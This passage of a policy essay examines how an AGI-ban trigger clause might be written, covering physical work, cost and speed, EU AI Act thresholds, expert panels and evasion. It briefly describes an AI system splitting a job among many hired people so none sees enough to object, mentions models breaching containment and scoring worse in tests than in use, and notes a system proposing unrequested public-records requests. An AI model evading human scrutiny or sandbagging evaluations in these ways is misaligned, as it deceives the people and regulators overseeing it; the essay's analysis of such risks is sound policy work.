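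The pessimistic version of Epoch AI's calculation also supports this side. It assumes that remote work is a poor substitute for in-person work. Under that assumption, even an unlimited number of digital workers would raise output to only about 1.9 times its current level, because the supply of people for in-person work would still limit it.

Both sides have a point, but they are concerned with different dangers. An AI system without a body could do a great deal of damage, but it would probably need physical abilities to hold on to power afterwards. A ban meant to prevent the damage shouldn't wait until AI systems can do physical tasks.

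### What robots could do by late 2026

Driving is the physical job in which machines have come furthest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a November 2026 Fortune article, reports on an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, of more than 270 million driverless miles. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company was giving more than half a million rides a week. But on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

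Whether AI is "better than humans at driving" therefore depends on whether the domain is city streets or all roads. It also matters whether driving is its own domain, since the example groups all physical work into one. If driving made up six of that domain's thirty points of economic value, and a company connected the example system to a driving system as good as Waymo's, its share of economic value would rise from 45 to 51 percent.

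General-purpose robots are much further behind. Yee and colleagues reported in late 2025 that most humanoid robots could work for only two to four hours on a charge. Advanced models cost $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale adoption. Robots still lacked the dexterity and awareness of their surroundings that most physical work demands.

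Robots have done useful work in factories for decades. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), the new development is the promise of machines that can generalise across tasks, objects and environments. *Physical AI* (2026), a review from October, leaves open whether current methods can support more than a growing set of predefined tasks. The goal it describes, "physical AGI", is a machine that can learn new skills in the world without being redesigned for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels of progress towards such a machine, modelled on those for self-driving cars, but its description of the most advanced robots includes self-awareness. Someone drafting a threshold that counts physical work would not need that condition, since a robot can stack shelves or guard a gate without being self-aware.

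### Counting the work a system can direct

A compromise is to leave out the system's own dexterity but count physical work it can get others to do. The UK draft bill is already close to this approach, because it still counts a skill as the system's own when people only carry out its directions.

The rule would be too generous if it credited a system with everything a hired plumber does, because any system that could pay a plumber would then count as being as good as one. A fairer test would give the system and a human supervisor identical crews and compare the results, so that any difference would come from how well each directed the work.

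The example system would probably lose this comparison because it is weak at running long projects. If that score rose to 1.0, the system might match a human supervisor, and its share of economic value would already be 60 percent. Suppose a crew can do a third of physical work, ten of the thirty points, by following instructions, as in packing a warehouse. The share would then be 70 percent. The other twenty points, for work like surgery or wiring a house, would still count against the system because instructions can't replace manual skill.

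For dangerous work, a drafter should set the bar below a professional's level. The worry is that the system's guidance could let an untrained person carry out a laboratory procedure they couldn't do alone, even if an expert would do it better. A similar concern led Anthropic to put safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

Systems already propose using other people's labour in small ways. While setting up Mollick's newsletter business, Fable 5.2 asked whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments, which would have required officials to look for documents. Mollick told it to produce a demonstration instead.

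Results from supervised crews would still be an imperfect guide to what a system could do in the world. Volunteers know they are in a test, whereas a person hired online might become suspicious and call the police. A system could reduce that risk by dividing a job among many people so that none of them saw enough of it to object. Examiners could test for this by giving the system a harmless task that looks suspicious as a whole and checking whether it can still get people to complete the parts.

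## Should cost and speed count?

A system's score doesn't include the cost of running it or of paying a hired crew it directs. The example system's 1.2 in scientific analysis could mean a good report produced in four minutes for fifty cents, or one that took a week of computing and cost more than a scientist would have charged.

A drafter can compare quality while letting both sides spend what they like. The drafter can also compare quality at equal cost, which gives the system the professional's fee as its budget, or at equal time, which gives both sides the same deadline. At equal time, the result depends heavily on the deadline. If both have ten minutes to write a ten-page report, the language model finishes when the person has barely started, but if both have a month, the person may well write the better report.

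### The example system on a budget

Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a typical job in each domain. The system's costs below are invented, like its scores.

| Domain | Score | System's cost per job | Better and cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 | $50 | yes |
| Software | 1.5 | $120 | yes |
| Cyber attack | 1.3 | $600 | yes |
| Factual knowledge | 1.8 | $2 | yes |
| Writing | 1.1 | $10 | yes |
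| Scientific analysis | 1.2 | $2,500 | no |
| Persuasion | 1.1 | $1,300 | no |
| Learning on the job | 0.4 | $300 | no |
| Running long projects | 0.7 | $10 | no |
| Physical work | 0.1 | $4,000 | no |

The system beats humans on quality in seven of ten domains. If it must also be cheaper, it passes in only five, so it no longer meets a "most domains" threshold. Its share of economic value falls from 45 to 28 percent.

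Equal budgets can also help a system. For $1,000 the example system could attempt a long project a hundred times, and the best attempt might beat the professional's. The system would then be ahead in six of the ten domains, a majority again. But someone would have to read all hundred projects to find the best one, which would use up the budget many times over.

### Definitions that mention cost

Surveys of AI researchers have included cost for years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked 352 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues gave a much larger group the same definition and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine has to meet both conditions, so one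 that does slightly worse work for a thousandth of the price doesn't count.

The 2024 survey also covered 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry, for which price was not a criterion. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year. AI could therefore achieve all 39 and still be far from "high-level machine intelligence" just because it was expensive.

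Descriptions of a forecast can easily leave out the cost condition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later forecasting survey with the full definition, including "more cheaply". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the 2025 forecasts as being about AI that is better than humans "at every cognitive task", without mentioning price. Both report that the typical forecaster expected such AI by 2030.

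Most proposals for a ban don't mention cost or speed. Sanders and Casar's summary, the Statement on Superintelligence and the definition in the UK draft bill all describe what a system can do, so, read literally, they compare quality regardless of cost.

### What good results have cost

*TasteVal* is one of the few tests that compare AI models' efficiency with that of skilled people. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include training a language model and making one resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A fixed coding agent writes and runs the code, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

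The main measure is the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the test, take the lower of the two sides' final scores and compare how much computing each side needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, whose cost was mostly salary.

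The 2.3 multiplier counts only the computing that the experiments used, so a model could think for any length of time without lowering its multiplier. Efficiency has also improved much faster than quality. Leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every fifteen months. Models could therefore reach a threshold based on efficiency well before one based on the best achievable result.

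The tasks were unusually tidy, with a quick and reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried these harder versions, which might have slowed them down too. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the model's result.

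Nobody has run the comparison at equal cost, which would mean spending $9,123 on the model too. The result would probably favour the model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, although the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

In one code-breaking case, there is no human cost to compare with the AI's. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of model time to find the attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about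 67 million.

The two years that HAWK survived expert review don't show that the model is hundreds of times faster than people, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full time. It's also unclear whether the model was cheaper. $100,000 would pay a researcher on $200,000 a year for six months, and nobody knows whether a good one would have found the flaw. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, argues that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics, so an expert might have found it.

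Anthropic spent a similar sum on a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found it in a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A fair price includes that checking, and the failed attempts:

cost per usable result = (c + v) / q

Here *c* is the cost of one attempt, *v* is the cost of checking it, and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs $20, checking costs $100 and half the attempts succeed, each usable result costs $240, twelve times the price of an attempt. An employer can therefore save very little by using a system even if each attempt costs far less than a professional's work.

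ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead of money or hours. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but a player that makes few moves may still spend a lot of time and money deciding on each one.

### How fast prices are falling

Whether a model is cheaper than a person can depend on how close it is to the limit of its ability. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, uses a 2025 METR chart to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on programming tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. These figures are probably too high, because Ord divides the most a model may spend on any task by the length of a typical one, and many tasks cost far less than the maximum. He also warns that the prices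 for OpenAI's models were estimates.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen rapidly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for tests of science, mathematics and programming. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the wider market, adjusted for each model's capability.

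| Source | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a fixed score | falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of a given benchmark score | falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | price per token (the unit of text that companies charge for), adjusted for quality | falls about 40 percent |
| Zhu | each model's own list price | falls about 7 percent |
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of running the leading models | rises 3- to 18-fold |

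In one of Roodman's examples, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, in early 2025 at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved a similar score for $0.0004, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

The estimates differ partly because Roodman follows only the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu follows prices across the market. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for a threshold, since a buyer can choose it. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, but he had only one set of token counts for that question, measured in the summer of 2026 and applied to every earlier month. Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test Roodman's figure.

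Leading models keep getting more expensive because the last improvements cost the most. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of 150 questions about analog circuits, a score of about 88 percent costs under $3, about 95 percent costs $8, and the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. New abilities therefore tend to be expensive at first and cheap later.

### Price decides for jobs

If a law is meant to protect jobs, cost should count. An employer won't replace a lawyer with a system that writes slightly better contracts for ten times the fee, except perhaps where a small improvement is worth a great deal. But many employers would accept slightly worse contracts for a hundredth of the fee. A threshold based on quality alone would wrongly cover the first system and miss the second, and one that required a system to be both better and cheaper would still miss the second.

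The number of digital workers a company can run also matters. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million, at a time when GPT-5 could do a task for $1 to $10. That many could affect tens of millions of people's jobs if the model can do the tasks involved, but 7 million is small compared with a world workforce roughly a hundred times as large.

### Why cost shouldn't exempt a dangerous system

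Comparing AI's cost with human wages is a poor way to assess the risk of catastrophic harm. A criminal who expects a $50 million ransom can afford to spend $5 million on an attack that a hired team would have done for $1 million. He may also be unable to hire a team, because most people with the skills would refuse. A state at war might pay a thousand times the wage. If the law counted only domains where AI is cheaper than people, the example system's persuasion would not count, even though a foreign intelligence service could easily afford the extra $300 a job.

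Someone could object that a ban that ignores cost will halt systems over feats that nobody could afford to repeat. A drafter could respond by counting only abilities within a plausible attacker's budget, say $10 million for a gang and $1 billion for a state. But an ability that costs $100 billion to use today would fall within the state's budget in under two years if its price dropped 13-fold a year, or in about three years if it dropped fivefold a year. These rates come from benchmark questions and may not hold for cyber attacks or weapons research. Still, they make a high price today a weak reason to exempt a system.

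Low cost, by contrast, is a reason for more concern, because it decides how many copies somebody can run.

### Speed and copies

Suppose a professional reviews 2,000 lines of software a day for security flaws, and an AI system finds exactly the flaws the professional would. It works ten times as fast and runs 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does the work of 30 reviewers. A thousand copies do the work of 30,000. A score of 1.0 would be correct for each copy, but together they could search a country's critical software faster than any security agency could hire people to do it.

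Speed also matters when someone is trying to stop the work. If an intruder needs three weeks inside a network, its defenders have three weeks to notice. A system that does the same work equally well in an afternoon is much more dangerous.

Companies already charge extra for speed. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes a fast mode for Anthropic's Opus models that ran 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price, and reports that many SemiAnalysis engineers would give up a little quality for the speed. At that price, the example system's $600 cyber attack job would cost $3,600 in fast mode. An examiner who combined the standard mode's price with the fast mode's speed would describe a system that nobody can buy.

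Estimates of how many copies could run are growing, though they measure different things. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on AI agents that could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion, if they all ran on cheap models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to *Counting AGIs*, the world would hardly change when human-level systems arrived if they were very expensive to run, whereas a hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like nearly doubling the US workforce.

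Extra copies are less useful when each step depends on the one before. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while more machines only allow more experiments in each round. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on parallel work could hold back AI research even with millions of virtual researchers. Higher speed isn't limited in the same way, because a faster system gets through the rounds sooner, at least until it has to wait for an experiment to finish.

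### Crossing the threshold after release

If a trigger includes cost, a system can meet it without any new training. In their preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn changed their software to make better use of caching, which avoids paying full price for text the model has already read. The cost of running the model they were testing fell about fivefold, with no measured change in performance. The same cut would bring the example system's cost down to $500 for scientific analysis and $260 for persuasion. Both would then be cheaper than the professional, so the system would pass in seven domains instead of five.

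Price cuts of that size may be unusual for a model already on sale. Most of the fall in the price of a given ability comes from new models, and Zhu's index shows existing models' list prices dropping only about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the example system's persuasion would become cheaper than the professional's in almost four years, which would give the system six domains and a majority. Its scientific analysis would take about thirteen years. A halt on training would therefore also slow the fall in prices, although cheaper chips and better software would keep lowering them.

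Another weakness of list prices is that the developer sets them. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold could charge $1,050 for every job a professional does for $1,000. An examiner would have to measure what the system costs to run, and the developer has most of that information. Professionals' fees can also change. If competition from AI halved them, the example system's $600 cyber attack job would no longer be cheaper than the human's.

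## How a trigger clause can be written and tested

A "most domains" threshold may require measuring what a system costs to run. The drafter also has to decide who fixes the domain list and the weights, who runs the tests and when, which version of the system they test, and what happens when the two sides disagree about the result. The audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* covers similar questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote the definition, who gains from each verdict, who certifies it, who checks it from outside, and who may change it.

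The European Union has answered most of these questions in law, though for a milder purpose. Its AI Act of 2024 gives the developers of the most powerful models extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but doesn't halt anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works.

| Question | The EU's answer for the most powerful models |
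|---|---|
| Who sets the line? | The Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can adjust the figure |
| Who measures? | The developer estimates its own computing use |
| When? | Before the main training run, with notice to the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the line |
| Which version? | Everything the developer does to a model from the start of that run counts as one model |
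| What if the developer objects? | The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime |

A developer can't leave the category by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a risk that still exists. A ban would need a similar rule, or any developer could offer a filter as its defence.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone other than the developer who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. This rule leaves a gap in the EU's answer on versions because, like MIRI's computing limits, it misses scaffolding, which uses no training computation.

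### How the EU turned "generality" into a number

The Act also has lighter rules for a much larger group, "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This wording is close to Sanders and Casar's "broad range of domains or tasks", and the Commission had to make it usable for companies that needed to know whether the law covered them.

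The Commission decided that a precise list of abilities wasn't feasible, so it checks training computation and type of output instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The figure comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so it reflects both, and 10^23 operations is typical for a model with a billion parameters. The Commission looks at the type of output because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

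A weather model trained with 10^24 operations fails the output check. A speech transcription model, also trained with 10^24 operations, passes both the compute and output checks, but the Commission still excludes it because it can do only one thing. A model below the compute threshold still counts if it is unusually general.

Because of these exceptions, hard cases still depend on the original wording, and "significant generality" remains undefined, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out. The two checks also don't refer to people or domains, so they can't separate a model that writes like a weak student from one that writes like a professional. The resulting category is very wide. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified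 at least 201 models over the threshold and another 126 that might be. That is tolerable when the consequence is documentation, but a halt on more than 200 models would be a much more severe measure.

The Commission also moved the line before it took effect. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives the working paper's figure as 10^22 operations, a tenth of the final 10^23. The Commission explained that the known models under 10^23 came from universities and research nonprofits and weren't representative of what the law was for. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that officials looked at which models the line covered and then moved it, and under a ban every company near the line would lobby for the same treatment. The figure was still 10^23 in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

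The Act's underlying test for the most powerful models is whether their abilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The Commission treats this as a moving threshold, so it rises every year. That suits supervision, which should follow the leading companies, but a ban with the same wording would cover the best model of any year, however weak it was.

### A test that counts domains

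In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), experts recruited by the Commission's research centre, outline a possible test of abilities. They start from 14 abilities and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They acknowledge that a different selection might be defensible.

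A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. To measure one ability, the examiner excludes questions that demand more of another. The system's level is then the difficulty at which it answers half the remaining questions correctly. Burden and colleagues want to tie these levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. Directly confirming that a question is at level 5 would take around 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

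Finally, the examiner either averages the levels or counts the abilities that reach a set level. Under the second method, a model might qualify if it reached that level in three of the four abilities. Both methods were tried on 15 models, using levels that had not yet been tied to human performance.

| Model | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average of 4.0 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
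| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | no |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | no |

The choice of mean hardly matters here, whereas it cut GPT-5's score from 58 to 16 in Fourati's calculation. The results differ mostly because the four abilities on this list all suit language models, and the list omits the memory storage, vision and hearing that lowered GPT-5's score. A drafter who chose a short list like this one would avoid most of the dispute over aggregation rules, but the test would also miss most of the unevenness in a system's abilities.

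Moving the line has a much larger effect. At 3.5, all four models in the table pass. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 roughly matches what experts would call general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but its average in their results is 3.90. At 4.0, a model with 14 billion parameters passes and one with 405 billion fails, the opposite of the order a computing limit would give. Burden and colleagues leave the final number to the authorities and warn that developers could exploit small changes in performance near the line.

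### Asking a panel

A drafter can also have people judge whether the clause has been triggered. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this after two earlier versions of their AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technology and the only public definition of AGI was the one in its Charter. A later agreement, reported by The Information in 2024, tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure but has little to do with what a system can do.

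The third attempt, in October 2025, relied on an expert panel. According to OpenAI (2025), if the panel decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment in April under which the revenue payments run through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

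The two companies, both with excellent lawyers, therefore preferred a date and a cap to a ruling on whether a system was AGI. A government can't copy that solution, because a date doesn't track how dangerous a system is. It would also need a different way to start the process. Under the October terms, the panel's job was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, which stood to gain from making one. No developer would declare its own system illegal, so a ban would have to let a regulator or a whistleblower bring a case, or include a rule that opens one automatically.

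The EU already has a working panel, whose members were appointed by the Commission in June 2026 and serve in a personal capacity. They can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, but they don't decide cases. After an alert, the Commission can place the model in the systemic-risk category even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members have also contributed questions to official requests asking OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment.

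Developers' first duties under the Act began in August 2025, ten months before the panel existed. Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials sent their first formal requests three weeks later. For a ban, ten months without a panel could be longer than the time between two generations of models, so a government would have to appoint the members before the law took effect.

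### Four designs

| Design | What settles a case | Earliest possible verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annex of tests | scores on tests that the law names | during training | tests go out of date, and developers learn them |
| Expert panel | a vote | once somebody brings a case | slow and hard to predict |
| Computing limit | one estimate | before training | doesn't measure ability |
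| Alternative conditions | whichever condition the system meets first | depends on the conditions | each condition adds false alarms |

A fixed annex is the most predictable option for developers, who can run the tests themselves, but it also shows them exactly what to avoid. From 1994 to 2004 the United States banned semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two features from a list, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar rifles. AI tests also go out of date. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues against relying fully on benchmarks because models soon reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones, and there is no agreed standard method. It supports using the amount of computing as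 an imperfect proxy for now, with a test of abilities as an alternative.

A panel can consider things that no test covers, such as the poor judgment Mollick found in Fable 5.2. But two panels might reach different verdicts on the same system, and a company can't know in advance what it will be allowed to build.

A trigger clause can list several conditions and apply when a system meets any one of them, as the UK bill does with its precursor skills. This covers a specialized system that a count of domains would miss. However, the clause has the faults of every condition on the list. If "most domains" is one of them, someone still has to measure whether a system meets it.

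These designs probably work better in sequence than as alternatives. A computing limit can determine which developers must notify the regulator and submit to testing, since developers know their computing plans before training begins. The annex can then decide the cases where every reasonable weighting gives the same verdict. The panel would decide only the remaining cases, such as the example system, by a deadline.

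Lawmakers also have to decide whether the developer may continue while the panel deliberates. Under the EU's rule that duties continue during an objection, the halt would stay in force. Whether that is fair depends on which is worse, wrongly halting the developer or wrongly letting it continue.

### Halting too early and halting too late

Let *E* be the cost of halting a system that was harmless and *L* the loss from letting a dangerous one go ahead. If *q* is the chance that the system is dangerous, halting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*E* and continuing has an expected cost of *qL*. Halting is the cheaper choice when

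q > E / (E + L)

Suppose danger begins when a system matches people, a score of 1.0, and test errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all true scores near the measured one were equally plausible before the test, the score at which the trigger should fire depends only on how the harm of missing a dangerous system compares with the harm of a false alarm.

| A dangerous system costs | Halt when the chance of danger exceeds | Trigger score |
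|---|---|---|
| a third as much as a needless halt | 75% | 1.07 |
| the same | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 0.87 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 0.77 |

The trigger should be below parity whenever triggering too late is worse than triggering too early. If it is nine times as bad, the example system's model alone, with a geometric mean of 0.86, falls just below the trigger, while the version with scaffolding, at 0.97, exceeds it. More accurate tests allow a trigger closer to parity. If the typical error were 0.05, the trigger for the same ratio would be 0.94.

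A low trigger would cause many needless halts. Of a hundred systems that scored exactly 0.77, about ninety-nine would be harmless. Opponents of a ban can fairly add that *E* isn't small, since a halt might delay medicines as well as chatbots. Supporters can reply that a needless halt does more harm the longer it lasts, so a quick review makes *E* smaller, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. In the EU, developers can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission singles out their model. A ban could allow reviews sooner, although governments sometimes find a temporary restriction hard to lift.

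### Jumps between generations

The calculation assumes that a regulator can identify a system just as it reaches the threshold, but scores rise in jumps. Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, more than doubled between July and November 2026.

If one generation can raise a score by 30 percent, a model at 0.77 could have a successor at 1.0. A regulator who could act only between generations would therefore have to set the trigger at 0.77. Allowing for measurement error as well, with a ratio of nine, would lower the trigger to about 0.64, which would halt systems that are clearly worse than people.

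Testing during training makes most of this margin unnecessary. Suppose a hundred-day run takes a system steadily from 0.7 to 1.3. An examiner who tests only at the end finds it 0.3 past parity, while one who tests every ten days finds it at most 0.06 past. In practice, abilities don't rise so steadily. A half-trained model also lacks the further training and scaffolding that will make it useful, so examiners would have to give it a quick version of both before each test.

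Developers can also forecast benchmark scores before a training run begins. The European Commission accepts such forecasts, based for example on how performance grows with scale, from developers who argue that their model isn't among the most advanced. A regulator could require these forecasts from all developers and treat a result far above the forecast as a reason to pause the run.

### Staying under the line

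AI companies usually want high scores, so testers worry that questions leaked into training data will make a model look better than it is. Under a ban triggered by high scores, a developer with the questions could train its model to get them wrong. An annex should therefore describe the abilities and the method but keep the questions secret, and examiners should replace them often. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled settings with restricted access, the same tools for every model and no human help during the test. The developer shouldn't choose the examiners. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

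A developer could also avoid the trigger by leaving some domains slightly weak. Making the example system 10 percent worse at writing and persuasion would lower both scores to 0.99, so it would no longer beat humans in most domains, and customers would hardly notice. The average would fall only from 1.08 to 1.06, so a clause based on the average is harder to evade this way than one that counts domains. Another remedy is to count any domain with a score of at least 0.9, which would force the developer to make the system 18 percent worse at both writing and persuasion. Examiners can also look at how customers use the system. If publishers are replacing professional writers with it, a writing score of 0.99 is worth retesting.

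A company could also avoid the clause by splitting its product into ten specialist models, each better than people in one domain, and a small program that sends every job to the right one. No single model would be better than people in close to a majority of domains. The EU's rules leave room for a similar workaround because they treat each large training run as the start of a new model. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^22 operations each would all stay under the threshold for general-purpose models, though together they would use nine times as much computing as the threshold allows for one. A clause can prevent this by treating as one system everything a customer can use through one product, as well as any set of models that ordinary software could join.

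Models may also do worse in tests than in use, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Drafting from a distance

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as a driving destination. The destination is clear from far away, but its boundary becomes unclear up close. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area, but after reaching Santa Cruz, the driver can't answer that question without a map on which someone has drawn the boundary.

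In 2018 everyone could agree that no system met the Charter's definition of AGI, because none outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. By September 2026 OpenAI's president thought Astra might qualify, and whether it did depended on details that nobody had settled earlier, when they seemed unimportant.

That is a reason to settle the details early, when few companies know which side of the threshold their products will fall on and so have less reason to lobby. Much of this advantage has probably gone for a "most domains" threshold, but it remains for higher thresholds, such as "essentially all cognitive tasks", and for comparisons with whole institutions.

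A drafter can also set the trigger early, at a point that is easy to identify. A driver told to stop at the California border knows exactly when to stop, well before anyone can argue about Santa Cruz. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a legal argument for this approach. It argues that courts can tolerate vague words in ordinary criminal law because a mistake there doesn't end civilisation, but that companies will find ways around a vague AGI ban. It attributes the success of nuclear treaties to their bans on concrete steps toward a weapon. MIRI's computing limits follow the same approach.

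Drafters who write the clause early know less about the systems it will have to cover. Burden and colleagues wanted their approach to stay relevant for only about two years. An early law should therefore fix the procedure but leave the tests easy to change, with a set date for replacing the tests. It could also let the regulator tighten the trigger on its own but require a vote in the legislature to loosen it.
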